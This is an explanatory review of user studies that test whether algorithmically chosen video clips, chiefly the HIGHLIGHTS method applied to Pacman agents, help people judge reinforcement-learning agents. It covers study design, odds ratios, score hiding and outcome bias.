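# Testing whether video summaries help people judge an autonomous agent

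## What a video summary of an agent is and what a user study has to show

A video summary of an AI agent is a short set of clips that an algorithm picks to show how the agent behaves overall. An agent is any program that makes a series of decisions on its own, such as one that plays a game, runs a robot vacuum cleaner or drives a car. The summaries are meant for people who have to rely on an agent they did not build. Since 2018, researchers have tested in experiments whether such people judge an agent more accurately after watching the clips.

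### Why people need a summary

In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) described three situations in which a person needs to know how an agent behaves: when choosing between interchangeable agents, when working alongside one (as a surgeon does with a surgical robot), and when deciding how much an agent may do without supervision. In each case, the person needs this knowledge before the agent acts.

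No one can describe an agent's behaviour in every possible situation, because there are far too many. A self-driving car's decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and readings from several kinds of sensor, and even a very experienced driver has never encountered most combinations of these. Such a driver may never have seen a child run into the road after a ball, or a tyre explode on the car in front.

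*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), the paper that introduced the clip-picking algorithm of that name, gives two reasons why letting her watch recordings instead works badly. Most of the footage is uneventful (the paper's example is a car stuck in traffic for an hour), and a viewer may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. The paper compares its approach to the highlight videos that sports scouts use to assess players. Those videos tend to show only a player's successes, but Amir and Amir wanted the summary to include an agent's failures too.

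### States, actions, rewards, policies and Q-values

The agents in these experiments mostly learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. At each time-step the agent is in a *state*, the information that describes its situation. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim of learning is a policy that collects as much total reward as possible.

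Amir and Amir, for example, used Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player steers Pacman through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. The state includes the positions of Pacman and the ghosts and which dots remain. The actions are Pacman's available moves, at most four. Eating an ordinary dot earns 10 points and eating a power pellet earns 50. For a limited time after eating a power pellet, Pacman can also eat ghosts for 200 points each.

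A *Q-value*, usually written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In an invented example, Pacman is at a junction. There is a power pellet to the left and an ordinary dot to the right, with a ghost close behind the dot. The rest of the game is worth 400 points if Pacman survives.

- Going left brings 50 points for the pellet, 200 for the ghost that Pacman can then catch, and the later 400, so Q(s, left) = 650.
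- Going right brings 10 points for the dot. In this version of the game a ghost gives chase with 80% probability; suppose that a chase always ends in capture and the end of the game. Pacman then has a 20% chance of collecting the later 400, so Q(s, right) = 10 + 0.2 × 400 = 90.

A policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value goes left. The gap of 560 points also means that a mistake here would greatly reduce the expected score. In an empty corridor, the Q-values for going on and turning back might be 420 and 415, so the choice would hardly matter. HIGHLIGHTS fills its summaries with moments where the gap is large.

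The example leaves out the fact that many learning algorithms give distant rewards somewhat less weight than immediate ones. It also leaves out the fact that a real agent learns its Q-values from experience, so they can be badly wrong, especially after little training.

### The definition of a summary

Amir and Amir start from recordings of the agent at work and define a summary as a set of k clips,

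T = (t₁, t₂, …, tₖ),

where each clip is a run of l consecutive states together with the action the agent took in each:

(sᵢ, aᵢ), (sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁).

The budget k reflects the limited time and effort a viewer will spend. With k = 5 and l = 40, she sees 200 of the recorded states. The clips in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) were 21 time-steps long, or about five seconds. The states have to be consecutive because a viewer learns very little from an isolated moment. For example, one second of a car's driving does not show what the car is in the middle of doing.

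In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) defined a summary more loosely, as a set of single state-action pairs. They also suggested that one could drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest summary that guarantees, for example, a certain coverage of the possible states.

Most of the algorithmic work goes into choosing which clips to show. Amir and colleagues list several candidates: states where the decision has large consequences, states that differ from one another, states the agent meets often, and, for a person choosing between two agents, states where the two would act differently. Another option is to pick the examples from which a learning program could best reconstruct the policy, in the hope that people generalise from examples in a similar way. This may not work, since nobody knows in advance how a given viewer will generalise.

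Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain an agent's policy, one sequence of its behaviour, or one action, and puts summaries in the policy group. A typical explanation of one action is a saliency map, an image of the state with the pixels that most influenced the agent's choice marked in colour. Amir and colleagues illustrate how a summary differs with the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. An explanation of a single decision would give the agent's reasons for prescribing a certain drug to a certain patient, while a summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would choose for each. The summary gives the doctor a broader view but no reasons, so she has to infer them herself and can get them wrong.

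### The parts of a user study

That possibility is why the clips need testing on people. Yet among 238 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, Saulières counts only 55 that ran a user study of the method they proposed.

A study of this kind needs a *ground truth*, an independent measure of the agents that researchers can use to mark participants' judgements right or wrong. Amir and Amir trained three Pacman players for different lengths of time and ranked them by average score. A ranking by score doesn't help if participants are judging what an agent is trying to do. For that, Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose training one agent on each of several reward functions, so that the researchers know every agent's goal because they set it.

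The study tests the rule for choosing clips, so everything else about the summaries should stay the same, including the number of clips and their length. Otherwise a better result might simply reflect more footage.

The study also needs a baseline. If 70% of participants pick the better agent after watching a summary, the choice of clips may not be the reason, because any footage of those agents might have worked as well. The usual baseline is a *random summary*, made of clips drawn at random from the agent's recorded behaviour, so common situations appear more often than rare ones. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the same kind of baseline under the name "frequency sampling". Amir and Amir added a second baseline, made of the first clips the agent produces, to imitate a person who watches from the start until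 she runs out of time.

Participants also need a task with a right answer. In an *agent selection task*, they watch summaries of two agents and choose the one they would have act for them. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw a summary and then chose the actions they expected the agent to take in states the summary did not show. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), which compares written summaries with video, participants had to match a summary to the right agent among three videos. Scores need to be compared with the rate for guessing, which is half with two options and a third with three. The clips also must not show the answer, so Amir and Amir left the game score out of theirs.

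Paying for correct answers gives participants a reason to try. Amir and Amir paid each participant $1.50, plus a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice out of nine. Without the bonus, participants asked which agent they would like to play for them could reasonably name the more entertaining one. Before making any choices, they had to read a tutorial on the rules of the game and pass a quiz on it.

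The last measure is participants' own ratings. They typically use a seven-point scale to say how confident they were in a choice, or which of two summaries helped them more. In the 2022 study of reward decomposition, participants responded to statements, including one about whether the videos contained enough detail to recognise an agent's strategy.

### Who sees which summary

In a *within-subject* design, every participant sees summaries from every method. Amir and Amir used this design, and each participant made nine choices, one for each combination of three agent pairs and three methods. The advantage is that each person is compared with herself, so someone who pays little attention will do badly with all the methods and the comparison between them stays fair. The weakness is carry-over, because a participant who has already watched the strongest Pacman player in one kind of summary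 may recognise its style in the next. Amir and Amir put the pairs in random order, which spreads this effect over the methods but does not remove it.

In a *between-subject* design, each participant sees only one kind of summary, and the researchers compare groups. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* showed each person one summary, and *From Actions to Words* assigned people to either text or video. This design prevents carry-over between methods, but the groups may differ by chance in skill or diligence, so the study needs more people to detect the same effect.

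Neither design can separate the effects of two changes made at once. In the 2022 study, one condition combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the kinds of reward that make it up. The researchers used still images instead of video in that condition because graphs of these components take time to read. Any difference between that condition and ordinary HIGHLIGHTS videos could therefore come from the added graphs or the lack of motion.

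### Being right and being satisfied

Researchers use *objective* measures to check what a participant did against the ground truth, such as whether she picked the better agent or predicted the right action. They use *subjective* measures to find out what she thought of the summary, such as whether it was clear or whether she felt she understood the agent.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers in this field rely too heavily on subjective measures. Ratings record opinions, and they can shift with the wording of a question or with who is asked. A person can also like a summary that misleads her. Gyevnar and Towers consider ratings a sensible way to learn what people prefer, but argue that an explanation has to be judged by its effect on what people do.

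Objective tasks also have problems. Predicting an agent's next action is easy to mark, but the answer can be easy to guess, and the task barely tests whether people understand the agent's strategy when a game runs to thousands of actions. Asking for the agent's goal does test this, but it requires training several agents with different goals. When a summary is meant to help someone choose an agent, the agent selection task is close to the real decision, so it seems right to give it more weight than the ratings.

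Confidence is the most useful rating to collect, because researchers can compare it with how accurately people answered. Amir and colleagues recommended checking whether confidence and accuracy are correlated. A summary that made people more confident but no more accurate would arguably do harm.

### How to read an odds ratio

Many of these studies compare two methods using an *odds ratio*. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The odds ratio is the odds with the new method divided by the odds with the baseline, so 1 means no difference and a value below 1 means the new method did worse.

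If 60% of answers are correct with the baseline, the odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.4 raises them to 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6 / (1 + 3.6), or about 78%. People are therefore 1.3 times as likely to be right with the new method, not 2.4 times, and the gain is 18 percentage points.

Researchers use this roundabout quantity because it comes straight out of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for answers that are either right or wrong. The model adds up influences on the logarithm of the odds, so it can separate the effect of the summary method from the fact that some pairs of agents are harder to tell apart than others. The cost is that the same odds ratio means different things at different starting points:

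| Correct with the baseline | Odds ratio 1.5 | Odds ratio 2.4 | Odds ratio 3 | Odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 71% | 75% | 83% |
| 60% | 69% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| 80% | 86% | 91% | 92% | 95% |

Amir and Amir call an odds ratio between 1.5 and 3 a small effect, one between 3 and 5 medium, and one above 5 large. These labels are conventions and can understate a result. If 60% of answers are correct at baseline, a "small" effect means 9 to 22 more correct answers per hundred.

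## The first experiments: choosing the better Pacman player from clips

Amir and Amir designed HIGHLIGHTS to show an agent at the moments when its choice of action matters most. They use a car as an example. In a city, one turning is often as good as the next, so a viewer learns little from the car's choice. But a car that misses its motorway exit may arrive much later, so the approach to the exit is worth showing.

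### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS gives every state a score, its *importance*, which is the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value in that state:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Suppose Pacman reaches a crossroads while a ghost approaches from the right, and the Q-values are 400 for left, 395 for up, 390 for down and 60 for right. The importance is 400 − 60 = 340. Three of the moves are about equally good, so the importance is high only because moving right would be disastrous.

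The formula is older than video summaries. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent advise a learning agent a limited number of times. One of their methods saved the advice for states where the gap was large. In a typical game of Pac-Man, they found periodic peaks in importance, while many other moves hardly mattered. Anyone making a summary has a similar problem, because they can show only a few moments from a long game.

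The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays. With the settings that Amir and Amir used in their experiments, it works like this:

1. The agent plays, and the algorithm keeps a running list of the last 40 states and the agent's actions in them.
2. At each new state, the algorithm computes the importance from the agent's Q-values.
3. As long as the summary has fewer than five clips, the new state gets a place. Once there are five, it gets a place only if it is more important than the least important state in the summary, whose clip then drops out.
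4. Ten steps after a state gets its place, the algorithm saves the running list as the clip. The clip therefore holds the 29 states before the important one, the important state itself and the 10 after it.
5. The algorithm accepts no other state until 50 steps have passed, so that clips do not overlap.
6. After 50 games, the five clips that remain are the summary.

The clips are stored in a *priority queue*, a list that keeps its least important item ready for removal. If the queue holds states of importance 400, 340, 310, 250 and 120, a new state of importance 200 replaces the 120, and the next state must have importance above 200 to be added.

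Amir and Amir chose to build the summary during play because this takes less time and memory than storing 50 whole games and searching them afterwards. But the result then depends on the order of events. If a state of importance 150 enters the summary and Pacman reaches a state of importance 400 twenty steps later, the algorithm skips the more important state because of the 50-step wait. This should happen mostly early in the run, when it is still easy for a state to enter the summary.

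### Keeping the clips different from each other

An agent's most important states are often similar. Amir and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue robot whose summary shows it avoiding one collapse after another. A more varied summary would also show how the robot handles poor visibility, a fire, or scattered victims.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV changes step 3 by comparing the new state only with the most similar state in the summary. The new state's clip replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. This requires a numerical measure of similarity. When a list of numbers describes each state, the straight-line distance between two lists is enough.

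Suppose the summary has four escapes from ghosts, with importance scores of 400, 380, 350 and 340, and one power-pellet scene with a score of 200. The agent then makes another escape, which scores 390. HIGHLIGHTS drops the power-pellet scene because it has the lowest score, so the viewer sees five escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the earlier one it most resembles. If that is the one scored 350, the new clip replaces it and the power-pellet scene stays.

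The rule preserves variety already in the summary, but it does not favor scenes that would add more. Suppose a new kind of scene has importance 300. If the clip it most resembles has importance 400, the new scene is left out, even though the power-pellet scene, with importance 200, stays in.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, removed the dependence on order by first recording 10,000 steps of play. Their version then sorts all the recorded states and works down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in the summary or to the states around that one.

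### A later formula for importance

Huber and colleagues also changed the formula for importance, to the gap between the highest and the second-highest Q-value:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a).

They used the Atari 2600 version of the game, where the agent has nine actions instead of four, including diagonal moves and doing nothing. In many positions, some of these actions have the same effect, such as "left" and "up-left". An agent may therefore rarely try some actions, and two of their three agents did avoid certain ones. The Q-value of a rarely tried action is little better than a guess and may be far too low. The original formula subtracts the lowest Q-value, so a single bad guess can make a state look important.

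The two formulas can rank the same states very differently. The first row below is the crossroads from the earlier example, and all the Q-values are invented.

| Situation | Left | Up | Down | Right | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost to the right | 400 | 395 | 390 | 60 | 340 | 5 |
| Power pellet to the left | 520 | 380 | 370 | 360 | 160 | 140 |
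| Ghosts below and to the right | 450 | 450 | 60 | 50 | 400 | 0 |
| Quiet crossroads | 420 | 418 | 415 | 410 | 10 | 2 |

If there were room for only one clip, the original formula would pick the position with two ghosts and the later formula would pick the power pellet.

The later ranking has some merit. A player that moved at random would avoid the single ghost three times out of four, so an agent that avoids it has not shown much skill. At the power pellet, a random player would find the good move only one time in four. But the later formula gives its lowest score to the position with two ghosts, where half the moves are disastrous, because there are two equally good ways out. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) does argue that a state is less critical when several actions are good, but someone who wants to know whether Pacman can escape from ghosts would probably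 want to see the two-ghost clip. The problem could be worse in the Atari game, because two actions with the same effect should have nearly the same Q-value if the agent has learned both.

Researchers still use both formulas. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which is about summaries for comparing agents, uses the later one in its HIGHLIGHTS baseline, while *From Actions to Words* gives the original. Two studies that report HIGHLIGHTS results may therefore have used different rules for picking clips. Huber and colleagues did not test with people which formula helps viewers more.

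Under either formula, a large gap means that the choice matters, but the agent may still choose badly. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes HIGHLIGHTS clips as representative of an agent's best performance, but a result from Clifford and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They collected whole runs of play from throughout an agent's training and ranked them by average importance. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the top five runs under the original formula all lasted the full 1,000 steps allowed, which suggests that the craft failed to land or wandered about. When Clifford and colleagues multiplied the gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five runs averaged 319 steps, and their average reward rose from 117 to 207. In their other test, a swinging-arm task called Acrobot, the two methods picked almost equally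 good runs. The LunarLander result doesn't really count against HIGHLIGHTS, because Clifford and colleagues were looking for the best runs, whereas Amir and Amir wanted a summary to include failures.

### The three players

All three of Amir and Amir's players used the same seven features of the game, which Torrey and Taylor had designed and which mostly describe distances. Each Q-value was a weighted sum of these features. The players differed only in how many games (or "episodes") they had trained on, which was 200, 400 or 2,000. Their average scores gave three comparisons of different difficulty:

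| Players | Average scores | Difference | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 episodes | 2,262 and 2,732 | 470 | high |
| 400 and 2,000 episodes | 2,732 and 3,826 | 1,094 | medium |
| 200 and 2,000 episodes | 2,262 and 3,826 | 1,564 | low |

In Torrey and Taylor's version of the game, a player that moved at random averaged 250 points, a perfect game was worth 5,600, and players with the seven features reached about 3,800. If the same scale applies here, the least-trained player scored about nine times as much as a random player, and the best player scored about as high as this kind of player can.

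Amir and Amir recruited 40 participants for the first experiment and 48 for the second through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant made nine paid choices, each between two summaries that came from the same method and left out the score. Participants also explained each choice in writing and rated their confidence in it.

The first experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips the agent produced. The second experiment replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Every summary had five clips of 40 states each.

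### Experiment 1: HIGHLIGHTS against random clips and first clips

Participants chose the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either baseline. The odds ratio was 12.09 against the first clips and 2.38 against random clips. Amir and Amir show the percentages of correct answers only in a chart. If half the choices were correct with the first clips, for example, an odds ratio of 12.09 would mean 92% were correct with HIGHLIGHTS.

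The figure of 12.09 is so large partly because the first clips were a poor guide. Dividing it by 2.38 suggests that the odds of a correct choice were about five times as high with random clips as with the first clips. The comparison with random clips is therefore a better test of whether picking clips by importance helps, and it showed a much smaller benefit.

The result was also less certain than the paper indicates. Amir and Amir report a chi-squared value of 6.93 for this comparison, with p = 0.001. Chi-squared measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if the two methods were equally good, and p is the probability of a departure at least that large by chance. For a comparison of two methods, 6.93 corresponds to a p of about 0.008, and p = 0.001 would need a value of nearly 11. The paper also reports p = 0.008 for an almost identical chi-squared value, 6.96. Either the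 6.93 or the 0.001 must be a misprint. If the p-value is wrong, the result still passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

HIGHLIGHTS beat the first clips on all three pairs of players. The difference between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips was significant only for the players with 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir think that the players with 200 and 400 episodes were too alike for any summary to help much, and that the players with 200 and 2,000 episodes were so different that even random clips made it obvious which was better. That is plausible, but the 40 participants made only 40 choices per method for each pair, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

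Participants' written explanations give some idea of how they decided. One chose a player because "He went the way I would have." With HIGHLIGHTS, participants typically named something they had seen the player do, such as eating ghosts, on the two easier pairs. On the hardest pair, they more often mentioned how much of the maze was clear or gave only a general impression.

### Why the first clips misled people about the best player

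Amir and Amir found the first clips particularly misleading in the easiest comparison, where the player with 2,000 episodes scored 69% more than the player with 200. They attribute this to the best player taking more risks early in the game. Participants often called that player risky, and one predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game before the other player's.

What the clips left out probably matters as much. The best player could escape ghosts and reach the power pellets, which let it eat the ghosts. The HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this, but only some of the random summaries did, and the first clips did not. Since a ghost is worth far more than a dot, a player can score more by letting the ghosts come close and then eating them. Someone who sees only the ghosts getting close could reasonably think the player was careless.

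Outside Pacman, people who watch an agent from the start instead of a summary could be misled in the same way. But the evidence is thin, because everyone apparently saw the same first clips of a given player, while each participant could see a different random summary. Clips from the start of another game might have misled people less.

### Experiment 2: adding diversity

In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest pair, the players trained for 200 and 400 episodes. The odds of choosing the better player were 4.2 times as high as with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.007). If people chose correctly 50% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, for example, they would do so 81% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Amir and Amir found no significant difference between the two methods on the other pairs.

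Part of the gain may come from an unusually poor result for HIGHLIGHTS, since participants in the second experiment did worse with it on this pair than those in the first. Amir and Amir argue that inattentive participants would have done worse with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV too, because everyone saw both. When they added the HIGHLIGHTS data from the first experiment, the difference remained significant. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly certain, but 4.2 may overstate its size.

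The participants' explanations suggest where the gain came from. They often mentioned that a ghost caught the 200-episode player in one of its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, or that the 400-episode player ate ghosts. A single clip of a failure can tell a viewer a lot, but it can also mislead, because even the best player gets caught sometimes. If its summary had happened to include that moment, people might have chosen the other player. To address this problem, Amir and Amir suggested that a summary should also tell viewers how likely each situation is.

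The second experiment also repeated the comparison with random clips, and HIGHLIGHTS did better than before:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Where the difference was significant |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips, experiment 1 | 2.38 | 400 and 2,000 episodes only |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips, experiment 2 | 3.06 | all three pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips, experiment 2 | 5.15 | all pairs taken together |

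When Amir and Amir combined the data from both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on every pair of players. This is the paper's strongest evidence that picking clips by importance is useful, because it comes from two groups of people and many different random summaries. However, the experiments covered only one game and three closely related players.

Published descriptions of these results mislabel the comparisons in places. When Amir and Amir describe the second experiment, they say the first had found a difference from random clips only for the "difficult" comparison, but the difference was in the medium one. Huber and colleagues say at one point that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the medium- and high-quality players, which they call the hardest pair. Their chart caption instead names the low- and medium-quality players, which agrees with the original paper.

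### Confidence and preferences

People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants chose correctly significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips for only one pair, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. They were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips for that pair.

The confidence results for the other two pairs are hard to interpret because of another slip. Amir and Amir write that participants were more confident with random clips on the "low-difficulty" comparison (odds ratio 2.214), and then that they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS on the "low-difficulty" comparison (odds ratio 2.3). One of these statements presumably refers to the high-difficulty pair, but it is unclear which. Either way, the method significantly affected confidence but not accuracy on both pairs.

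The pattern in the second experiment was similar. Participants were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on both the hardest and the easiest pair, but more accurate only on the hardest. They were also more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers judge a summary by what is in it because they cannot tell what it leaves out, so even a poor summary may seem sufficient.

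In a separate task, participants saw two summaries of the same player, made by different methods, and rated which was more helpful. In the first experiment they tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS, but the preference was significant only for the best player. For that player, the median rating was 7 out of 7 against the first clips and 6 against random clips, where 4 meant no preference. Amir and Amir offer two explanations. A good player has more skills to show, so the choice of clips matters more. The summaries of the weaker players may also have been worse because those players had less accurate Q-values.

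The second experiment provides little evidence that people preferred the more varied summaries. They leaned towards HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for the 400-episode player, but the p-value was 0.1, which Amir and Amir call marginally significant and most researchers would not count as a finding. There was no difference for the best player.

### When a weak agent's Q-values choose its clips

The most serious limitation that Amir and Amir identify is that HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values. Suppose a poorly trained player reaches the crossroads with the ghost on the right, but has not learned that ghosts are dangerous. Its Q-values might be 300 for left, 295 for up, 290 for down and 285 for right. The importance is only 15, compared with 340 for the well-trained player. If the weak player goes right and the ghost catches it, HIGHLIGHTS will probably leave that moment out of the summary, and a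 viewer could miss the kind of mistake she most needs to know about.

The formula's history points to the same problem. Torrey and Taylor took it from Clouse, who had used it to estimate how confident a learning agent was. They argued that it measured importance better in their work because they computed it from a fully trained teacher's Q-values. Amir and Amir went back to using each player's own Q-values, including those of players with little training.

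As a remedy, they suggest combining the importance values of several agents, so that no agent alone determines which of its moments people see. This might also make comparisons fairer. When clips are chosen using each player's own Q-values, a viewer may see one player in a difficult position and the other in an easy one, and must then work out how much of the difference is due to skill.

The experiments do not show how much weak Q-values harm a summary. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the 200-episode player did include at least one serious failure, a clip of a ghost catching it. But that player already scored far more than random play, so its Q-values must have been reasonably informative. Amir and Amir did not test an agent that had learned almost nothing, or one that played well except for a single blind spot.

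## Hiding the score, and what still gives the outcome away

In most agent selection tasks, the right answer is the agent with the higher average score. If the clips show the score, a participant can compare the scores and ignore how the agents play. She might then do as well with badly chosen clips as with well-chosen ones, so the researchers would learn little about the clips. Amir and Amir left the score out of their Pacman videos for this reason.

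The average scores still determined which choices were correct and earned the bonus, but participants had to find the higher-scoring player from its play.

Participants can learn the right answers from the bonus if they are told after each choice whether they earned it. The same three players appeared in all nine choices, so anyone told their results could have worked out the ranking and then just tried to recognise each player's style.

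### How researchers hid the score

Huber and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal version 2021) used the Atari version of the game, which shows the score on the screen, and covered the score with black pixels. They say they covered the "bottom half" of the screen, but that would have hidden much of the maze. They probably meant the strip below the maze, which shows the score and Pacman's remaining lives.

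Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, cropped each image of the same game to the playing field, which removed the score and the display of remaining lives. Removing the lives is sensible, because they show how often the ghosts have already caught Pacman. Participants saw still images instead of clips, with five game states for each agent, chosen with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Some participants also saw an altered version of each state, in which the agent would have acted differently.

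In *I Don't Think So*, participants compared agents that play Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. Amitai and Amir used the average game score as the ground truth, but they do not mention in the main text whether the videos showed the score. If the videos did, both groups would have seen it, so it could not easily explain why one group did better, but it would make the success rates themselves harder to interpret.

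| Study | Material | Score | Ground truth for the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, 2018 | Pacman clips | left out | average score |
| Huber and colleagues, 2020 | Atari Pacman clips | covered with black | average score over 10,000 recorded steps |
| *I Don't Think So*, 2021 | Frogger clips | not mentioned in the main text | average score over 10 games |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Atari Pacman still images | cropped out, along with the lives | average score and average survival time over 50 games |

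Hiding the score matters less when participants have to predict an agent's next action, because the score doesn't show what the agent will do next. In a retrospection task, where participants describe the agent's strategy, a visible score could help a little. For example, if the score hardly rises while Pacman runs around the maze, the agent is probably not trying to earn points.

### What viewers can still see

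Viewers who know the rules can still work out part of a hidden score. If Pacman eats 12 dots, a power pellet and two ghosts in a clip, he has earned 120 + 50 + 400 = 570 points. One of Amir and Amir's participants reasoned this way, writing that a player "is eating ghost so earning more points." Such reasoning seems legitimate, since the viewer has just watched the play that earned the points.

The state of the maze is a worse guide, because most of the dots may have disappeared before the clip began. One participant chose a player because "B has more of the screen cleared." Another thought that a player "seems to have eaten more dots on the whole." But the number of missing dots depends partly on how long the game has lasted, which a viewer does not know.

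Suppose a maze starts with 200 dots (an invented number), and a viewer sees an early clip of a strong player and a late clip of a weak one.

| | Strong player | Weak player |
|---|---|---|
| Dots eaten per step | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Steps shown in the clip | 61 to 100 | 461 to 500 |
| Dots eaten before the clip | 30 | 115 |
| Dots eaten during the clip | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the maze cleared at the end | 25% | 62.5% |

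A viewer who compares the mazes will choose the weak player, while one who counts the dots that disappear during the clips will choose the strong player. A visible score would not help the first viewer, because at 10 points a dot it would show 500 for the strong player and 1,250 for the weak one. The running score in a clip differs from the average score used as the ground truth, so hiding it can also keep it from misleading participants.

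The maze gives some clue to the outcome. If random clips come from all stages of the game, a player who clears dots faster will tend to have emptier mazes. But five clips may be too few for differences in stage to average out, and the rule for choosing clips may favour one stage. If the Q-values are accurate, the expected loss from getting caught is larger early in the game, because more points are left to win. HIGHLIGHTS might therefore pick more clips from early in the game, when the maze is still full. Amir and Amir did not report which stages their clips came from.

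A capture is more striking than a half-empty maze, and it can mislead people too. Suppose ghosts catch one player every 1,000 steps on average and a better player every 2,000 steps. A summary of five random 40-step clips will show a capture about 18% of the time for the weaker player and 10% for the better one. When only one of the two summaries shows a capture, someone who rejects the captured player will be wrong 32% of the time.

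### Outcome bias

Psychologists have studied a related mistake, called *outcome bias*, in how people judge each other's decisions. People tend to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when they learn nothing new about the decision from the outcome.

Baron and Hershey (1988) ran the classic experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They point out that learning from outcomes is often reasonable. If we know only that a decision ended in disaster, we have some reason to think it was bad. To show a bias, an experimenter therefore has to tell the judge everything the decision maker knew, including the odds.

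In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

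Each student rated both versions of every case, with other cases in between. Across the seven pairs, the average rating was 0.70 points higher after a success. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, so no one could repeat an earlier answer. The average ratings were:

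| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

These differences are 1.1 and 0.77 standard deviations, both large by the usual conventions. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists this study as the only replication of the 1988 paper. But Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, call the tendency pervasive and cite other evidence for it, including work on ethical decisions.

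Some of Baron and Hershey's participants rated how willing they would be to let the decision maker decide for them. People face a similar question in an agent selection task, where they choose an agent to play for them. Outcomes therefore probably also influence people who watch clips of agents, although none of the four studies in the table above tested this.

Viewers have many chances to make the same mistake with Pacman. The ghosts occasionally move at random instead of chasing him. Running through a gap that is safe only when they move randomly is usually a bad move, but in a clip where it works, the player may look skilful.

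Unlike participants in the medical experiments, people who watch clips do not know the odds, so a capture or an escape gives them some real information about the player. They make a mistake only if they give it too much weight.

Telling viewers to ignore outcomes would probably not be enough. Baron and Hershey found that people who thought outcomes should not count still let them count. In the replication, most people thought outcomes should count, with average answers between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Even among those who said outcomes should not count, ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations between success and failure. The 95% confidence interval was wide (0.21 to 1.08) but excluded zero.

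### Changing the clips

One remedy is to start both agents from the same saved moment of a game. In the example with 200 dots, both players would start with the same maze, so any difference at the end would come from the play in the clip. The clips in *I Don't Think So* show what two agents do from the same state.

Matched starts require a simulator that can return to a saved state, and an agent may play badly from a position it would never have reached by itself. Luck after the start still matters, so it would help to run each start several times and show a typical result. Showing the same stage of the game is not enough, because the "first clips" in Amir and Amir's first experiment did that and still misled people.

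Another remedy is to end each clip one or two steps after the agent's decision, before the outcome is visible, so that viewers have to judge the move itself. Amir and Amir's clips continue for ten steps after the important state, which can be long enough to show a capture or an escape.

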